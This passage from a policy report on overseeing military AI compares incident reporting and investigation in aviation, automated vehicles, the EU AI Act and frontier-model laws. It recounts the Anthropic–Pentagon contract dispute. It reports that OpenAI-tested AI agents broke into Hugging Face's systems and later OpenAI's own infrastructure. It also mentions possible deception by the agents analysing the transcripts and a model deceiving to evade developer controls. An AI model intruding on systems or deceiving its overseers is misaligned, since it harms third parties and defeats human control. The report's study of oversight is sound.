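Even with this access, investigators can find that records are missing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event before anyone switched it off. Boeing also had no record of who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory. Investigators still established that bolts were missing, partly from a photograph taken during the work. A weapons investigator would need records from the factory as well as the battlefield.

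The NTSB has only a few hundred employees, who can't know every aircraft in detail, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. The parties' engineers help collect the facts, but parties may not send lawyers or insurers. Parties can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause.

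This gives a company that may be at fault an early view of the evidence. The board can restrict that access, as it did in June 2024 after Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the panel investigation. Investigators would find it hard to exclude the manufacturer of a weapon with learned software, because its engineers may be the only people who know how they trained each version.

Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Relatives can use the facts that investigators collected, but need their own experts to argue what caused the crash. Without this rule, companies would have a strong reason to dispute every sentence of a report. The American military's safety privilege serves a similar purpose by keeping the analysis confidential, whereas the NTSB publishes its analysis. The NTSB's arrangement seems better for the public, because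 a family can at least read why the aircraft crashed.

This kind of incident reporting would also suit autonomous weapons, with secret details removed. Foreign victims can rarely sue over an American attack, so the risk of lawsuits is a poor reason not to tell them why it happened.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, started requiring crash reports in June 2021. It sent its order to 108 companies, including car makers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

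The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together but needs a human driver to watch the road throughout. It applies to a crash if either system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This prevents a company from leaving out a crash because its software handed control to a human one second before impact. A similar rule for weapons would cover a munition that locked onto a bus by itself and then prompted its operator to confirm.

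Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report crashes with lesser damage monthly. The form has fields for where and how the crash happened, what the vehicle was doing, and what data exist, and space for a full account.

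The 2025 version relaxed several of the earlier rules:

| Subject | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within one day and update after ten | Report within five days and update if there is new information |
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | Report monthly, however small the damage | Report monthly, but leave out some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less |
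| Crashes involving several companies | Each company reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Months with no crashes | Report that there were none | No report |

The last change saves paperwork but makes it harder to tell what a missing report means. A company's declaration that it had no crashes may later prove false, whereas a company that files nothing can more easily say that it overlooked a crash or never heard of it. A military reporting system should keep the monthly declaration, which would take a unit with nothing to report only a few minutes.

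A company must report a crash even if all it has is an unverified allegation from a customer, a lawsuit or the news. This rule would be especially useful for weapons, because the unit that fires often can't see whom it has hit. Iranian media reported the strike on the Minab school within hours. Under an equivalent rule, the time limit for reporting the strike would have started with those news reports, whether or not the military believed them.

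NHTSA kept its 2025 rules after considering public comments, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026). It refused to require reports of near misses or total mileage, or independent checks of companies' reports, partly because of the extra work. It also argued that checks would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA plans to turn the order, which otherwise lasts until April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

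The existing system takes fairly little time. NHTSA expects companies to spend two hours on each report and 19,208 hours a year across the industry, about the work of ten full-time employees.

Incident reporting can lead to quick repairs. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless car company Avride after 16 reported crashes, some of which involved unsafe lane changes. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles, with all updates due by the end of the month, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

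Crash reporting can miss dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from driving past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place, and Waymo had reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The crash order therefore did not require Waymo to report these incidents. Outsiders had noticed the problem, and the Austin school district had footage from its bus cameras.

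### Why the counts are not rates

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. The count for cars and other light vehicles rose from 65 in the second half of 2021 to 495 in 2024. In its paperwork estimate, NHTSA assumes about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year for the next few years, and 3,704 involving driver assistance.

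These numbers do not show whether the vehicles became more dangerous, because many more of them were on the road and companies don't have to report how far the vehicles drove. A company with 300 crashes in 100 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 30 crashes in 3 million miles. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to report their mileage every quarter for at least five years, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

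The count also includes many crashes that the automated vehicle probably did not cause. Wiacek found that in about 60% of crashes with the system on, the vehicle was standing still. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies with better data links may report more crashes simply because they hear about more. For the same reason, a weapon with an excellent recorder could look worse than one with none, so an overseer who compared only the totals would reward the military for recording less.

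### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The written report they filed that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but its follow-up report ten days after the crash did not correct the earlier account. These facts come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's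 Office for the Northern District of California.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, and state regulators later imposed a $112,500 penalty. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company cooperated for three years and improved its safety compliance.

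The fines were small for a company that was costing General Motors well over $1 billion a year. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. A fine would mean even less to a defence ministry, since taxpayers would pay it. Suspending a weapon's approval after a false report would be a much stronger threat, although ministers might overrule the regulator in a war.

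A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators. Federal law bars vehicle manufacturers from retaliating against employees who report safety problems to NHTSA, and generally requires NHTSA to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Cruise still did not correct its written account, so a military regulator should not rely on whistleblowers alone to expose a false report.

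### Confidential and public reports

Confidentiality encourages people to report mistakes that nobody else would have noticed, but it limits what the public can do with the reports. A reader of the ASRS database can learn that crews keep misreading a particular chart, but usually not which airline employs them, so nobody can hold that airline to account from the report alone. NHTSA's data name the company, so passengers and journalists can ask it questions, but the company has a reason to reveal as little as possible. Tesla marked the full accounts of all its automated driving crashes as confidential business information until 2026, when it released all 17, according to Electrek.

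Aviation treats near misses and accidents differently, so it doesn't have to choose between confidential and mandatory reporting, and an armed force could do the same. If an operator cancels an attack on an ambulance, a confidential report would be best, because the operator may be the only witness. If the weapon hits the ambulance, the unit should have to report it and the government should publish at least the main facts.

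Some parts of the civilian systems would be easier to reproduce than others:

| Civilian mechanism | Possible military version | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| NASA receives reports | An office outside the armed forces, with secure computers and cleared staff | Real anonymity in a small unit, where colleagues may recognise the event |
| Waiver of penalties | A rule that binds commanders and military prosecutors | Protection for anyone who reports a suspected war crime of their own |
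| Public database of near misses | A secret one, open to every unit and ally with the same weapon | Public scrutiny, because the reports could show an enemy how to fool the weapon |
| NTSB | A board that answers to Congress and publishes edited findings | Safe and early access to the scene |
| Flight recorders | Data that the weapon sends before impact, and logs from its launcher | Anything the weapon could not transmit because of jamming |
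| Companies and unions as parties | The manufacturer, testers and operators | Anyone to speak for the people the weapon hit, unless the law gives them a place |
| Mandatory crash reports | A five-day deadline for any alleged attack on the wrong target | Customers and lawyers to bring allegations to the regulator |

An investigation is much harder when an armed group holds the wreck, as happened with Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Separatists controlled the area and handed over the recorders several days later, but Dutch investigators could not begin recovering the wreckage until November. They still identified the type of missile from the damage and metal fragments. A small munition leaves much less wreckage, and an enemy holding the pieces could hide them or release only those that suited it.

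Mandatory reporting also needs a regulator that can notice when reports are missing. NHTSA checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and public complaints. In a war there may be no police report, but aid workers, local journalists and satellite images could provide a second list of wrongful attacks. A regulator could also compare the two lists to estimate how many attacks are missing from both.

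Suppose an army reports 40 wrongful attacks in a year, aid workers document 50, and 20 attacks are on both lists. The army's list includes 20 of the aid workers' 50, or 40%. If it includes the same share of all wrongful attacks, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an attack more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists would probably include a strike on a city hospital and miss one on a remote road, so the true total would probably be higher than 100.

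## Outside testing and incident reporting for civilian AI

Crash reports for driverless cars cover only one use of AI. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since passed broader laws that require companies to assess some AI systems before selling them and to report serious incidents afterwards. These laws matter for weapons because armed forces now buy much of the same software as everyone else. But most of the rules are very new, and the most detailed, the European Union's AI Act, does not apply to military use.

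### Who assesses a high-risk system

The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act, including hiring, policing and border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, check its training data, build in automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Who then assesses the result depends on the type of system:

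- **Regulated products** go through the assessment that already applies to that product, often by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved for the job.
- **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official European standards. If it has, it may assess itself.
- **Systems for the other listed purposes** need only the provider's own assessment.

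A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, or for detecting people crossing a border, does its own assessment of the software. Regulators can check that assessment later and demand the documentation, the training data and in some cases the source code, which is more than any outsider can demand about a weapon. But a regulator needs a reason to check, and may not have one until something has gone wrong.

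Providers choose and pay the notified bodies, which is a familiar weakness. The Act requires these bodies to be independent, and a national authority can withdraw their approval. The rule on biometric systems will let more companies assess themselves once the official standards are finished.

The Act's treatment of updates is a more useful model for weapons. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. An approval for a munition could work the same way. It might allow engineers to retrain the software on winter pictures, provided the retrained software still mistook no more than one bus in 1,000 for a launcher. Nobody would then have to decide under pressure whether an update was minor.

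### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider to report a serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or to serious damage to health, property or the environment. It also covers those that lead to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

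Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone may have died and two days for a widespread infringement, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The regulator then has seven days to act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* adds that the organisation using the system takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for example if it gets no answer within 24 hours.

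The provider also has to investigate. Until it has told the regulator, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A similar rule would be valuable after a wrongful attack. Engineers would want to patch the software at once, and they could do so if they kept an untouched copy of the old version for investigators.

The article covers harm but not near misses, so the civilian equivalent of a cancelled attack on an ambulance would not have to be reported. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for a "serious" incident as vague. The provider also judges whether its own system was a likely cause. The American crash-reporting order avoids that problem by requiring companies to report a crash whether or not their software caused it.

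None of this has been tried much in practice yet. The high-risk rules for the listed purposes were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published on 24 July delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law also delayed the rules for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so companies will probably have little to report under it before December 2027, even if the article itself formally applies earlier.

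### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The EU AI Act excludes military AI partly because the EU has only the powers its members have given it, and its founding treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each state. Any member could still copy the Act's rules into its own law on military AI. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This reason is less convincing, because international law has no equivalent of the Act's detailed duties on logs, testing and incident reports.

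Many products have both civilian and military uses. Suppose that a company makes software that spots people in drone video:

| What happens | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to an army | No |
| It sells the same software to border guards and an army | Yes, to the product, but not to the army's use of it |
| Border guards use it first, and an army later adapts it for targeting | Not to the army's use |
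| An army uses it first, and later lends it to the police | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |

In the second case, the army gets a product that has passed a civilian assessment for a different job. Software that reliably finds people near a border may be unable to tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. A military buyer could easily mistake the product's official conformity mark for evidence that it was tested for military use.

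### State laws on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to their developers since January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
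|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | National regulator | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases |
| California | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a public safety authority if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York | A safety incident with a frontier model | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

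California's definition also covers some incidents that cause no actual harm. It includes a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and so presumably most military operations.

California keeps individual incident reports confidential and must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. This resembles the aviation system for reporting near misses, except that companies can be fined for not reporting and don't get a waiver of penalties if they do. California also requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models, but doesn't require them to use any.

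### Testing by invitation

Outside testing of frontier models is therefore mostly voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body and one of the main testers, examines models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, sometimes before their release. The government funds it, so it doesn't need money from AI companies, but it relies on them for early access and cannot block a release. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, also relies on access that companies agree to give.

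A METR inquiry in 2026 shows how much an invited investigator can achieve and what the company still controls. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident, describes the terms of the investigation unusually frankly.

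OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

Within those limits, the access was good. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They first worked from about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, for a total of about 1,300. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this it estimated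 that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on their shared message board. But most transcripts were missing a small part, so METR believed that it had only slightly more than 90% of that activity. Both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, but it would be hard to leave out many transcripts without such a comparison revealing it. An auditor of weapons could similarly compare mission logs with the number of munitions a unit had used.

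The three investigators could not read every transcript. Working ten hours a day for six days, they would have had about eight minutes for each one, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Reading one million tokens takes roughly 50 hours. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledges that these agents made errors and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. An inquiry into a large drone swarm would face the same volume of records and should use analysis software from a company with no stake in the result.

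OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. Under their agreement, METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It admits that the need for good relations with companies and the fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators again affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

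The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This safeguard is worth copying in investigations of secret weapons, because readers would at least know whether the missing passages mattered.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed even after OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR has since called for deeper investigations of what causes such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. An AI company can refuse all of this, but an airline must give its flight recorders to the National Transportation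 Safety Board.

### The dispute over Claude

Military buyers can draw on civilian testing, but the model they buy may differ from the one tested. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon, had weaker built-in safeguards than the commercial version. It gave prompts a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. An outside evaluation of the public model is therefore only partial evidence about the military one. The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new Claude model themselves before using it, without Anthropic's supervision.

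Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon also prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to remove all its restrictions and accept any lawful use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy extended this demand to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

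Anthropic's main reason for the limit on weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had based the proposed limits on knowledge of how the models fail and was not second-guessing military operations. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address things that AI makes possible. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

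The Pentagon's basic objection was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is right, the objection has some merit, because a crew facing incoming missiles has no time to call a supplier. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, stressed the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

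Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin also noted that Michael kept negotiating after the designation and wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

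On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon over a separate designation under a 2018 law. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This can be reconciled with Lin's findings, because a company that cannot alter an installed model could still train the next one differently, although the Pentagon's own tests might reveal the change.

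The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude it from defence work, but Lin's ruling rejects the much wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against the August decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

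### What a supplier's terms can do

Whoever wins in court, a supplier's terms are a weak substitute for public oversight. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic might never have found out, just as Amodei did not know what part Claude had played in the strike on the Minab school.

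The limits covered autonomous warfare but could still allow software that proposes targets for people to approve. People hit by mistake had no rights under the contract, and the public had no say in it. The company could also relax these limits, as it had relaxed most of its other limits during the negotiations.

Even if a supplier holds firm, the only result may be that it loses the sale. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If one of them accepts any lawful use, the Pentagon can build the same weapon with a different model. The "any lawful use" standard that the Pentagon wanted is not a system of oversight either. American law does not ban autonomous weapons or set a maximum error rate for them, so a weapon can be lawful to use even if it has been badly tested.

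Anthropic did know how its model fails, and an overseer needs that information. Congress could require every supplier to give it to the Pentagon's test office and an outside auditor, and to report faults discovered later. Congress would also have to protect suppliers from retaliation for these reports. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the appeals court's decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A company that fears losing all its government business over a disagreement may also hesitate to report a fault, such as software that has started mistaking buses for launchers.
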